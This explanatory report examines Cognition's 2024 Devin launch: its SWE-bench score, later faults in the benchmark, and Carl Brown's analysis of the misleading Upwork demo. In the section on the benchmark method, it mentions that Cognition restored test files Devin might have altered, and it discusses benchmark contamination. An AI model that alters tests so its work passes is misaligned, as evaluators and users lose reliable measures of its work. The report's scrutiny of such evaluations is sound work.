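# Cognition's 2024 launch of Devin and the outside checks of its claims

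## What Cognition claimed in March 2024

On 12 March 2024, the startup Cognition announced Devin, an AI agent that writes software, as "the first AI software engineer". It cited a record score on a public benchmark and showed a video in which Devin takes on a job from the freelance site Upwork. A month later the programmer Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through that video frame by frame and accused the company of lying about it. People who argue over the episode often confuse three questions: whether Cognition described its evidence truthfully, how well Devin worked in 2024, and how well agents of this kind work now. Each question needs its own evidence, because Devin could have been a decent product with a misleading advertisement, or a poor one that later improved.

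### The product and the company

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text, including computer code) that works in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, other software runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step, until it stops. Devin's tools were a command line, a code editor and a web browser, all running in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that protects the user's own files from mistakes. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, by Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu (2024), claimed that Devin could plan and carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions".

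In early 2024, most programmers knew simpler tools such as GitHub Copilot, the market leader, which suggests the next few lines of code as a programmer types. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, and still plans the work, runs the code and notices when it breaks. With an agent, the programmer hands over a whole job. Ashlee Vance (2024), in *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them*, gave the example of a website that maps every Italian restaurant in Sydney, for which Devin searches for the restaurants, collects their addresses, then builds and publishes the site. An agent's work is also harder to judge. A programmer sees each Copilot suggestion as it appears, but somebody has to read the log or the finished code to judge a long agent run.

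Wu had founded Cognition with Steven Hao, its chief technology officer, and Walden Yan, its chief product officer. Vance, who profiled the company for Bloomberg on launch day, counted ten staff and wrote that it had been a corporation for only two months. The staff split their time between Airbnbs in Silicon Valley and home offices in New York. Cognition had already raised $21 million in a round led by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. The launch post also advertised the team's ten gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Wu alone had won three, according to *Cognition*, a profile by Yuan and Chen for the investor-run Contrary Research. The medals are good evidence of the team's programming ability but not of Devin's, though they probably made the post's other claims easier to believe.

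### Four claims and the evidence for them

The claims came in two places, Wu's blog post and a tweet from the company's account, and the two lists differ slightly.

Cognition's broadest claim, in the blurb of Wu's post, was that Devin was "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". The company supported this with a set of short videos. In one, Devin reads a blog post and then runs the image-generating program the post describes. In another, it builds and publishes a website that simulates the Game of Life, a simple world of cells on a grid. In others, it fixes bugs in the code for a programming book, sets up the training of a language model, and repairs logarithm calculations in sympy, a Python algebra library. Outsiders could do little with these videos beyond watching them. Cognition had picked the tasks and the runs, and Wu didn't say how many runs failed. He also didn't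 define "fully autonomous". In the same post, he said Devin takes feedback and works through design choices with its user, and Devin expanded the Game of Life website as a user asked for one feature after another. Whether that counts as full autonomy depends on the definition, so even someone with access to Devin would have had trouble testing the claim.

Cognition offered the least evidence for its claim about job interviews. Cognition (2024) wrote in the launch tweet that Devin "has successfully passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies". Wu's post does not repeat this. Neither text includes a company name, an interview question, or a comment from anyone who assessed an interview, so outsiders had nothing to check.

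The benchmark score was much better documented. SWE-bench is a collection of 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from Python projects on GitHub, and a proposed fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues it attempted, against a previous best of 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that had been told which files to edit. Wu disclosed that the test covered a random quarter of the benchmark and promised a technical report, which Cognition published three days later. Because the issues and tests are public, outsiders could see what Devin had been tested on, although they could not rerun the test themselves. It is harder to judge how comparable the percentages are.

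Wu wrote that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs from Upwork "and it could do those too". Wu's post still included that line in June 2026. According to the tweet, Devin had completed "real jobs", but the launch post has a video of only one. A patient outsider could check this claim, unlike the interview claim, because the job posting and the code it referred to existed outside Cognition and could be compared with the video.

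Almost no one could check the claims by trying Devin, because Cognition ran a waitlist and chose whom to admit. SiliconANGLE's *Cognition launches Devin, a generative AI-powered coding engineer* (2024) described a private preview open to only a few journalists, including Vance. He had asked Devin for a Pong-style game and a website built from scratch, and it finished both in under 20 minutes. This was an outside test, but a small one on easy tasks. ETCentric's *Startup Cognition Launches AI Software Coding Engine Devin* noted that the company had not yet allowed independent testing.

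Cognition disclosed neither Devin's architecture nor the language models it used, as The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming* noted. Yuan and Chen later wrote that early versions relied on models like OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In March 2024 outsiders could only guess at this, so they could not tell how much of Devin's performance came from Cognition's own work and how much from a model that any competitor could rent.

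The Decoder published perhaps the most informative and least enthusiastic early report on Devin. It followed the experiments of Andrew Kean Gao, a computer science student with early access. Devin built him a working browser extension that gathers the code in a repository (a project's stored files) into a single text file. It made good progress on a chess game against a language model, but then froze. It also published a website charting Antarctic temperatures over time, but the chart was unsatisfactory. Gao thought the real achievement was the interface and the system built around the model.

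### The Upwork demo as a viewer saw it

On Upwork, a client posts a job, freelancers send proposals, and the client interviews and hires one of them. The sums are often small. An ordinary listing from 2025, *YouTube Automation Video Idea Creator*, offered a fixed $50 and had attracted fewer than five proposals. Saying that someone "completed a job on Upwork" normally means that a client hired them, accepted the work and paid.

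Cognition called its video "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. The job came from a client who wanted "to make inferences with the models in this repository", which means running computer-vision models that someone else had trained. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports that Cognition gave Devin that opening sentence of the posting and told it to "figure it out". Brown's analysis would later focus largely on the next sentence. In the video, Devin then writes and debugs code to run a model, samples the results and compiles a report.

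To a viewer, the video seemed to show Devin completing a whole freelance job, from a real client's vague request, through some errors, to a finished report, without human intervention. Technically competent people took it that way too. At the start of their harsh review, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) recalled a video of Devin "independently completing an Upwork bounty".

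Cognition claimed more in the text beside the video than the footage showed. In *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Tangermann quotes the company's promise that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks" on Upwork, and Brown understood Cognition to be saying that viewers would see Devin get paid. The footage shows Devin working, but it does not show a client hiring Devin, accepting the report or paying for it.

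Cognition described Devin's work in four ways. In the caption, Devin runs a model and writes a report. In the sentence above the caption it "could do" real jobs, in the tweet it has "completed" them, and in the text beside the video it makes money. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, but Cognition showed only the same recording for all four.

### How people took it

The strongest version of the claim, that Devin was doing paid work on Upwork, was the one that spread. Palazzolo (2024), in *When Does ‘Fake It Till You Make It’ Just Become ‘Faking It’?*, recalled that the Upwork demo went viral and that people across X and Reddit declared software engineering dead as a career. Brown complained of "a bunch of people" saying that Devin was "taking jobs off of Upwork and doing them". When Santo (2024) covered the dispute on the podcast Changelog News in April, he still summarised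 the demo as Devin completing freelance jobs and getting paid for them.

Prominent people in the industry were hardly more careful. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called Devin's demo the first of any agent that "seems to cross the threshold of what is human level and works reliably", in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *On Devin* (2024). A demo video can't establish reliability, because it shows only one attempt. People who had used Devin also praised it. Alex Atallah, a former chief technical officer of the marketplace OpenSea, said it was the first agent he had used that felt like "a real, useful person", according to LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024).

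Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI and its risks, had no access to Devin and relied on other people's accounts to judge how much to believe. He reasonably assumed by default that all demos were "supremely cherry-picked", but two accounts changed his mind about Devin. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had written that these weren't just cherry-picked demos and that Devin was, in his experience, "very impressive in practice". The developer Mckay Wrigley had published half an hour of himself using it. Mowshowitz gave Wrigley's account somewhat less weight because, in his view, Wrigley always finds everything in AI great. He called Collison a credible source and did not discount his account, although Wu had thanked Collison for his support in the same paragraph of his post that announced the funding. Based on these accounts and Vance's article, Mowshowitz called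 Devin a "quantum leap" over earlier efforts at multi-step tasks.

Mowshowitz also considered an argument that doesn't require access to Devin. A sceptical post argued that anybody who really had an AI engineer would use a thousand copies to build everything instead of selling it. Mowshowitz agreed that the decision to sell puts some upper limit on how good the product can be, but he thought the limit was quite high, because a company with an engineer to copy still lacks managers, architects and ideas, and customers supply data that improve the product.

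He misread one figure. He wrote that Devin could do real Upwork jobs some of the time, "13.8% of the time?!", and later referred to "(presumably the easiest) 13.8% of Upwork projects". That figure is Devin's SWE-bench score, and the launch materials give no success rate for Upwork jobs. Though a careful reader, he had combined two claims that appeared next to each other in the announcement.

Mowshowitz's essay depends less on the demo than one might expect. He agreed that automating software engineering was at least three to five years away, and he wasn't worried that this version of Devin would build its own successor. He would have been afraid to run it on his own computer, and suggested isolating it from his files and passwords, though Wu's post had already described a sandbox. His larger fear was that companies were racing to give goals, tools and internet access to ever more capable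 systems, which he expected to lead to AI that improves itself. A doctored video would not have affected that argument, but it would have weakened his other conclusion, that the field was further along than it had looked a week before.

His readers were divided. One commenter under the essay predicted that Devin would be "just a bunch of GPT-3.5/4 calls" held together by an unprincipled pile of prompts. *Breakthrough in AI agents*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, linked to the essay. In the replies, one person asked what to email to members of the European Parliament, while a software engineer called Devin "very overhyped" and a repackaging of existing capabilities.

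The best-argued doubts came from Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers. In *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, Orosz (2024) asked whether the launch was a threat or a marketing stunt, and leaned towards the stunt. He observed that the only evidence available was video demos and the accounts of people with access. By Cognition's own figure, Devin solved about one GitHub issue in seven. Orosz would expect a junior engineer to do at least as well and a senior one to solve nearly all seven. He also looked for parts of Cognition's website that Devin had built and found none. That last point is weaker than it sounds, since a young company may have many reasons for building its home page by hand.

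Orosz also argued that claiming to replace software engineers altogether was one of the few ways left for a coding startup to get noticed. Copilot had more than 1.3 million paying developers across 50,000 companies, at about $20 a month, a price that a startup with heavy computing bills could hardly beat. Customers would have little reason to switch to another coding assistant. This explains why Cognition might overclaim, but it doesn't show that it did. Judging from the videos, Orosz thought Devin was an advanced agent that could switch between certain tools, but still very much a prototype in progress. He supposed that the waitlist was by then full of companies with high expectations, which Cognition would have to meet.

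## What the SWE-bench score measured

Three days after the launch, Cognition published a report on how it got the 13.86% score. Outsiders could check far more in the report than in the videos, and most of it holds up. But people made flawed comparisons with the score, and some misunderstood what it was a percentage of.

### One item, step by step

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a code change submitted for review before it is merged into a project. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 items.

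One SWE-bench item comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx did not properly format the heading "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The system being tested receives the text of that report and a copy of the Sphinx code from before the problem was fixed, but not the tests used for grading. It has to produce a change to the code. The grading program applies that change, adds the tests that came with the human fix, and runs them along with older tests of features that should still work. If any test fails, the item counts as unsolved.

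SWE-Llama, a model the benchmark's makers had trained for such tasks, edited the right function in this case but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. The edit failed a test that runs with the setting off, so the model got no credit.

The average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code. The human fix adds or removes about 33 lines, usually in one or two files, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change. This is real engineering work, but it is narrow, because somebody has already described the problem and decided what counts as solving it.

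### How Cognition tested Devin

The benchmark's makers had tested plain language models, so Cognition had to adapt the procedure for an agent. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin received the issue text in a standard prompt and a copy of the project with its Python environment. It then had 45 minutes to work without further human input. Cognition deleted the project's later history, which would have contained the human fix, and removed the link to the GitHub copy. After each run, Cognition restored any test files Devin might have altered, then added the hidden tests and ran them. Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen issues.

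These were sensible precautions. The research organisation Epoch AI has run a later version of the benchmark, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* describes deleting the later history too. Epoch AI also cuts off network access, whereas Devin had a browser and could in principle have looked up the fix online. Cognition acknowledged this risk and wrote that its staff had inspected the successful runs by hand to rule it out. It published the test harness (the code that runs and grades the attempts) and Devin's code changes. Outsiders can use these to grade the answers again, but they can't verify the inspection, because a code change doesn't show how Devin arrived at it.

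Devin's score of 13.86% comes from a sample of 570 issues, so it depends partly on which issues were chosen. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.1386 × 0.8614 / 570), or about 1.4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 17%. The score's two decimal places therefore mean very little, but the choice of issues can't explain the lead over 4.80%.

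Cognition also described individual runs, including failures. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, included a suggested line of code that used a variable before it was defined. Devin copied the line, ran a test, got errors, corrected the line and passed. A plain model that answers only once can't test and correct its code this way. In another scikit-learn issue, Devin had to add the same option to every dataset in the library. It added the option to several but missed two, so it failed the item. Cognition noted that many successful edits changed only one line.

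In a side experiment, Cognition gave Devin the hidden tests along with the issue, and it solved 23% of 100 sampled items. Programmers often write the test first and then the code that passes it. Cognition rightly said the result could not be compared with other SWE-bench scores. The experiment also exposed a fault in the benchmark. One item from Django, a framework for building websites, has a test that passes only if an error message has the exact wording expected, which nobody could guess without seeing the test. A system working from the issue alone therefore could not get a perfect score.

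Cognition also acknowledged in the report that Devin's underlying models had trained on data from these same popular projects and might have seen some of the fixes, which could instead have inflated its score. Cognition answered that the models it was comparing Devin with had the same advantage. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know how Devin would do on private code. Somewhat reassuringly, Jimenez and colleagues found in the original benchmark paper that most models did about equally well on issues from before and after 2023, which suggests that they weren't simply reproducing newer versions of the code.

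### The comparison with 1.96% and 4.80%

Both older scores in the announcement are for Claude 2, a language model Anthropic released in 2023. In the unassisted setting, a search system picks files that share words with the issue, and the model writes its answer from those. In the assisted setting, the model receives exactly the files that the human fix changed. In both settings it answers once, without running any code or opening other files.

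The unassisted setting severely handicapped the models. In the configuration that scored 1.96%, the search system found none of the right files for about 65% of the items. Jimenez and colleagues described their experiments as a baseline of the simplest approaches and encouraged others to try agents, so Devin's sevenfold improvement on 1.96% was over a deliberately basic starting point.

The launch post muddled the two settings. Wu wrote that Devin was unassisted, "whereas all other models were assisted", but the 1.96% he had cited a few lines earlier is the unassisted score. The explanation is probably innocent, since Wu may have been referring to a chart like the one in the technical report that shows only assisted baselines. But a reader who took his sentence literally would believe that the best earlier model had scored only 1.96% with assistance. In the technical report, Cognition labelled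 the settings correctly, conceded that neither was "strictly comparable" to Devin's, and charted the stronger baselines.

Devin differed from Claude 2 in two ways: it worked in a loop with tools, and it ran on different, undisclosed models. The 13.86% score alone isn't enough to tell how much each difference contributed. *SWE-agent*, an open-source agent from Princeton, made it possible to estimate this. It gave existing models a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and let them run programs and react to the output. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) then compared the same models with and without the loop.

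| System | How it worked | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | one answer, files from a search system | 1.96% |
| Claude 2 | one answer, given the right files | 4.80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | one answer, files from a search system | 1.31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent | loop with tools | 12.47% |
| Claude 3 Opus | one answer, files from a search system | 3.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent | loop with tools | 10.46% |
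| Devin | loop with tools | 13.86% (of 570 issues) |

SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 1.31% to 12.47%, or 286 of 2,294 issues, with no change to the model. On a 300-issue subset called SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% in one answer, 11% with only a command line and 18% with the full set of SWE-agent commands. So adding a loop and decent tools to a model anyone could rent was enough to produce nearly all of the lead Cognition had advertised. Wu credited Devin's abilities to "advances in long-term reasoning and planning". Cognition may have made such advances, but the benchmark score is weak evidence for them.

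The fairest comparison uses the same issues for every agent, and *AutoCodeRover* (2024), a paper about another agent built on GPT-4, does this for the 570 issues in Cognition's sample. It reports that Devin solved 79, SWE-agent 77 and AutoCodeRover 72 on a single try. The two-issue difference between Devin and SWE-agent is well within chance. With three tries per issue, AutoCodeRover solved 107. SWE-bench's website dates SWE-agent's release to March 2024, the month of Devin's launch. Devin's record was genuine when Cognition announced it, but within weeks SWE-agent, a free university project, had roughly matched it.

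Some outsiders also used the answers Cognition had published. *MAGIS* (2024), which describes a system that divides work among several language-model agents, compares that system with Devin on the 140 issues both had attempted. The MAGIS system solved 21 and Devin 18. The paper warns that the comparison might not be fair, since Devin had to find its way around the whole project and nobody outside Cognition knew which model it used.

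### From GitHub issues to Upwork jobs

As described above, Mowshowitz mistook the SWE-bench score for a success rate on Upwork. A forum post sharing his essay with effective altruists repeated the mistake in a summary by the language model Claude 3 Opus. The summary described Devin as completing "real-world coding tasks on Upwork without human intervention", with "13.8% of" in square brackets before that phrase. The brackets suggest that the person who posted the summary added the figure by hand, presumably to tone the claim down. The edited claim was more modest but still false, and the precise figure probably made it more believable.

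The SWE-bench score does not show how often Devin would succeed at Upwork jobs, because a freelancer often has to work out what the client wants and get unfamiliar software running first, whereas Cognition set up the environment before Devin began. Researchers later built benchmarks from freelance jobs, but the 13.8% score did not come from any of them.

### What became of the benchmark

OpenAI tried to fix the faults in SWE-bench with a smaller version, released in August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the items, three reviewers to each, and kept 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. Most later scores refer to this version, so they are not directly comparable with Devin's. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the full benchmark but scored 22.4% on the Verified leaderboard reproduced in *UTBoost* (2025), a paper about gaps in the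 benchmark's tests. The March 2024 version of Devin would probably have scored in the twenties on Verified as well.

Models have since come close to a perfect score on the test. Claude Opus 5 leads with 97% in *SWE-bench Verified*, a table last updated on 1 September 2026 by Vals AI, an independent testing company. The model used only a command line and averaged under ten minutes and $1.29 per issue. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have so little room to rise.

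OpenAI later abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found that 59.4% of the problems had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for humans and models alike. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some problems. It concluded that further gains in score increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

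Given those findings, 97% is surprisingly high. About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, and Claude Opus 5 failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 that OpenAI's reviewers thought nearly or entirely unsolvable. It may have seen the answers, or newer models may be better at guessing what a badly written test checks for, but the score alone can't show which. Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores since 2024, however, because Cognition had admitted to the same overlap with training data when Devin solved one issue in seven.

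OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reported that the leading models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

Even when the tests are sound, a fix that passes them may be incorrect. In 2024, the AutoCodeRover team checked by hand the 78 SWE-bench Lite issues on which their agent had passed the tests. They judged only 51 of the fixes to be correct, meaning equivalent to the human developers' fixes. If the same share applied to Devin's 79 successes, its score would fall to about 9%, though that is a guess based on a different agent and a different set of issues.

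For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them, and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected AI code was merely untidy, while some broke other features or failed to fix the problem. METR cautioned that the agents had a single attempt and no chance to respond to review, as a human contributor would, and that the newest model it tested dated from 2025.

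Cognition now makes much the same criticism of the kind of benchmark it used to launch Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, a post on the company's website, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cited METR's experiments and objected that tests like SWE-bench's check whether code works but not whether it is well written. Cognition had maintainers of 36 open-source projects set tasks and define what they would merge. In June 2026, the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition doesn't currently plan to publish the tasks because it fears that models will train on them. Outsiders therefore have less to check than they had in 2024 with Devin's 79 solved issues.

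## What the April 2024 analysis of the Upwork demo found

Outside checks mostly supported Cognition's benchmark report but not its Upwork demo. Carl Brown showed the demo's problems in an April 2024 YouTube video by comparing the footage with the job posting and the code the posting referred to.

Brown has worked as a developer for more than 37 years, at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and various startups, according to Larson's podcast interview for freeCodeCamp, *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*. He uses AI coding tools but objects to the hype around them. A year after the Devin video, Brown (2025) wrote in *Internet of Bugs Newsletter* that recent advances in AI had encouraged him, but that AI was good at repeating what it had memorised and bad at judgement. When the head of the startup investor Y Combinator announced that AI had written 95% of the code at about a quarter of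 its current startups, Brown guessed that most of this was autocompletion. He tends to discount such claims, so it matters that other people can check most of what he found in the demo.

Brown titled his video "Debunking Devin: 'First AI Software Engineer' Upwork lie exposed!" In its description, which Santo read out on Changelog News, he wrote that Devin's poor showing was unsurprising given the state of generative AI, and that he wouldn't normally have bothered to debunk it. He said he did so because Cognition had lied in the text accompanying its video, many people had "uncritically parroted the lie", and non-technical people had come to believe that AI might soon replace programmers.

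### The sentence Devin never received

The client's posting had three sentences. The first, which Cognition passed on to Devin, asked for someone to run the models in a specific repository. The second, as 80 Level reproduces it, began "Your deliverable will be detailed instructions on how to do it" and specified an EC2 instance, a server rented from Amazon. The third asked for an estimate. Devin produced code and a report on the model's output instead of the instructions the client wanted.

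*Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024), an article from Gun.io, a company that hires out human developers, reproduces Brown's list of what those instructions should have contained. The repository, roadDamageDetection2020, holds models that detect road damage. The client would need to know which type of server to rent, which operating system to put on it, and how to install the supporting software, including PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and CUDA, which runs calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Because the code was four years old, somebody had to either update it for current versions of Python or recreate the old setup. The client also had to get images onto the server and the results off it.

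This is Brown's best-supported finding, because it requires only comparing the posting with the prompt. It shows less about Devin than some people concluded. 80 Level wrote that Devin failed at understanding the problem, "the most important part of the job", but Devin could not have understood a sentence that was missing from its prompt. The article then called the omission a significant error by the company.

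Brown also argued that the hard part of a developer's job is going back and forth with the customer to establish what needs doing, and that AI "just isn't capable of" it. The demo can't support his claim about AI. Devin asked the client nothing, but Cognition had cut the request down to one sentence and told Devin to figure it out, which did little to encourage questions. A fair test would have given Devin the whole posting and someone to talk to.

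Brown then did the task himself. The repository's README explained how to run the models, and he found that its instructions still worked after he changed one line. He told viewers that once he had a suitable server, he had to "run literally two commands with the right paths". Devin apparently didn't use the README and wrote its own code, which the job did not require.

The phrase "two commands" understates the job, however. Nearly everything on Brown's own list of deliverables is setup that has to be done before anyone can run those commands. According to 80 Level, the client had got stuck on this setup, unable to match the versions of the software components. Other people could easily fail at setup that takes a developer with decades of experience half an hour, which is presumably why the client was willing to pay for instructions.

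80 Level's information about the client comes from a YouTube video by a man named Felipe, who goes by Computer Vision Engineer. According to the article, he created the job and his video points out Devin's mistakes. If so, the customer himself has confirmed Brown's main finding. But 80 Level doesn't explain how it established that Felipe posted the job, so his testimony is best treated as unconfirmed. The wording of the posting is enough to support Brown's finding without it.

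### Bugs, odd commands and hours

Much of the demo shows Devin running into errors and fixing them. Brown found that some of the files Devin was editing did not exist in the client's repository, and inferred that Devin had written them itself. He told viewers that the fixes "aren't relevant at all" because they corrected Devin's own code, though a viewer would naturally assume that Devin was repairing faults in the repository.

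Anyone with the video and the repository can check that the files are missing from the repository. That Devin wrote them is an inference, though very probably a correct one. An agent asked to run somebody else's model will usually write a few scripts to do it, and Cognition's own caption reads "writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model". Taken literally, the caption fits Brown's explanation quite well, but it doesn't make clear whether the bugs Devin fixes are in its own code or in the repository's.

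Some later accounts stated this finding more strongly. The Information wrote that Devin had "likely" created the bugs, but 80 Level stated as fact that Devin had created the faulty file. V0ldek, a forum user summarising a machine-learning engineer's article, wrote that Devin creates nonsensical bugs to show off its ability to solve them. Nothing in the footage supports V0ldek's version. Programmers and agents routinely write code that fails and then correct it. In a similar case from its benchmark runs, Devin copied a faulty line, saw the errors and fixed it. Correcting its own mistakes is useful, but much less impressive than finding a fault that the repository's human authors had missed.

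Brown also criticised the quality of the work. Devin wrote its own low-level loop to read a file, which Python's standard library can already do. It also ran commands of the form `head -n 5 foo | tail -n 5`. The first part takes the first five lines of the file `foo` and passes them to `tail -n 5`, which prints the last five lines it receives. Since `tail` never receives more than five lines, it doesn't change the output, and a competent programmer would have no reason to include it.

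These oddities are evidence about how well Devin worked but have no bearing on whether Cognition was honest. One viewer guessed that Devin wasn't running on GPT-4, reasoning that GPT-4 wouldn't make such mistakes. That was probably wrong, since Yuan and Chen later reported that early versions relied on models like GPT-4 Turbo.

The video makes the work look quick, but Brown noticed that the timestamps in Devin's chat window stretch over many hours and into the next day. The Information put the total at more than six hours, for a task that should have taken half an hour. Timestamps record when messages appeared, so the total includes any time Devin spent waiting for a person or for a long computation. The half hour is Brown's time on one attempt, after he had studied the video closely. It's also slightly unclear what he finished in that time. 80 Level writes that he answered the client's real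 question, but Gun.io quotes him talking about replicating Devin's results, which would take less time than writing instructions for a stranger. Devin was almost certainly much slower than Brown, but the evidence doesn't support a ratio as exact as twelve to one.

### Where the false statement was

Brown's accusation of lying is about the video's written description, which he took to mean that viewers would watch Devin get paid. The video shows no client hiring or paying Devin, so the description is false regardless of what Devin can do.

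Cognition's launch tweet also said that Devin had "completed real jobs on Upwork". That is wrong too for the one job Cognition showed, since the client had asked for instructions and Devin didn't write any. Brown's analysis couldn't rule out that Devin had completed other jobs that Cognition never showed. It also doesn't settle whether Devin "could do" such jobs, which is the weakest of the claims and the one Wu made in the launch post. Devin might have written decent instructions if it had been given the full posting, but nobody tried this on camera.

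Whether the false description was also a lie depends on what its writer knew. Somebody at Cognition shortened the client's request, so at least one person there knew that Devin had not received the whole job. In the online discussion of Brown's video, one programmer argued that the footage contained no lies and blamed whoever wrote the description, probably someone in marketing, and any manager who let it through. He had seen salespeople make claims over engineers' objections at his own workplaces. Another commenter replied that the engineers should have known how the company was using their work, and that he saw no sign that any of them had objected. Outsiders can do little more than guess what the writer knew, but the company was responsible for the text either way.

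Some people claimed far more than Brown had shown. Walker (2024), in *Devin's Upwork "side hustle" exposed (Changelog News #90)*, wrote that Devin "seems to be out as a complete scam". The AI newsletter Turing Post later summarised Brown's video as being about a "staged demo" and "phantom files". These phrases suggest that Cognition faked the footage, or that Devin did not do what appears on screen. Brown's evidence suggests instead that the recording was real, because the pointless commands, self-inflicted errors and long delays are what one would expect from a mediocre agent. A company faking a demo would presumably have made the agent look more competent. V0ldek, a critic of the company, noted with some relief that Devin had not turned out to be a team of badly paid humans.

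In the same post, V0ldek also mocked a second Cognition demo, in which Devin took an hour to write tests for some arithmetic code. Another user looked at the prompt and thought it described a different calculation from the one V0ldek named, so V0ldek had probably misread the task. The criticism still held, because both agreed that the tests were easy to write.

### Cognition's reply

Turing Post reports that after Brown's video spread, with help from Gergely Orosz, Cognition's team "jumped in to clarify", but its text does not include the clarification. The fullest account of a reply is second-hand, from Shawn Wang, a writer and podcaster on AI engineering known as swyx. In an interview with the Changelog podcast later in 2024, he recalled that the man who made the video had "owned up to it" and had said he was sorry and shouldn't have done it.

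swyx was defending the company, which makes his concessions more credible. He agreed that Cognition had overstated its claim and should not have published it. He also added something that went beyond Brown's findings. A human, he explained, had acted as the bridge between Upwork and Devin, and again between Devin and the messaging service Slack, with which Devin had no integration at the time. Some of what viewers saw was therefore "not the true Devin experience". He compared the video to a game trailer that shows an artist's idea of how the game should eventually feel. Makers of game trailers, as he acknowledged, tell viewers when they are doing this. Cognition had called Devin "fully autonomous" and hadn't mentioned a human.

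Even if the apology happened as swyx described, Wu's launch post still contained the sentence about Upwork jobs more than two years later.

### Objections to Brown's case

swyx's main objection was one of proportion. By his count, Cognition had released nine videos and one of them overstated what Devin could do. He thought people were letting that one mistake hide a very good product. On 6 April 2024, about a week before Brown's video took off, he had told his followers on X to "ignore everyone who hasn't used it". According to Turing Post, he had used Devin to ship an app to Apple's App Store, to convert a website from one programming framework to another and to work on some games. He found it slow, expensive, bad at design and clumsy with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. It was still the best coding agent he had seen.

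Swyx's 2024 account is better evidence of Devin's usefulness than any of Cognition's videos, because he chose the tasks himself and reported the faults. He told Changelog that he had no vested interest in Devin, though Cognition had given him early access and had spoken at his conference. He later joined the company, which doesn't make his account dishonest but is relevant when weighing it. On joining, he wrote that Cognition had been unable to say many things it wanted to because it "couldn't really substantiate them", a standard the Upwork video did not meet.

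swyx also pointed to admirers who, he argued, "cannot be bought", naming Patrick Collison of Stripe and Fred Ehrsam of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Neither man needed Cognition's money. But the launch post thanks Ehrsam as well as Collison for his support, so neither was a disinterested witness.

One of the Changelog hosts was unmoved. He had joined the waitlist but never got access, so he could only take swyx's word for it. He added that if a company lied in its marketing while trying to make a splash, he would remember the lie. swyx was talking about how good Devin was and the host about whether to believe Cognition, so they could both be right. One programmer called it "somewhat intellectually dishonest" to pick apart a demo while ignoring the testimonials on Twitter, but this conflates the same two questions. Testimonials can show that Devin was useful, but they can't make the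 description of the video true.

Brown told viewers that "Devin can do some impressive things", and wished that the company had been truthful and content with what Devin could do. Gun.io describes a test that fits his assessment. A user named Mervin Praison asked Devin to copy every page of his website into text files. On the first try it captured only 6 of 76 pages, and he had to ask for a deeper crawl. Gun.io still rated this as a stellar job on a simple task, with a little help from the user.

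Other defenders thought Brown had given too much weight to how long Devin took. They argued that an agent that takes a day to do an hour's task could still be worth having if it costs a fraction of an engineer's pay. That's true in principle, but somebody has to review the agent's code, and several programmers replied that reviewing bad code is slower and more tiring than writing good code. A colleague who needs the result also can't plan around an agent that may or may not finish. Even swyx, who liked Devin, had called it pricey. The argument doesn't apply to the Upwork case, because a client who asked for instructions has little use for a report, even a cheap one.

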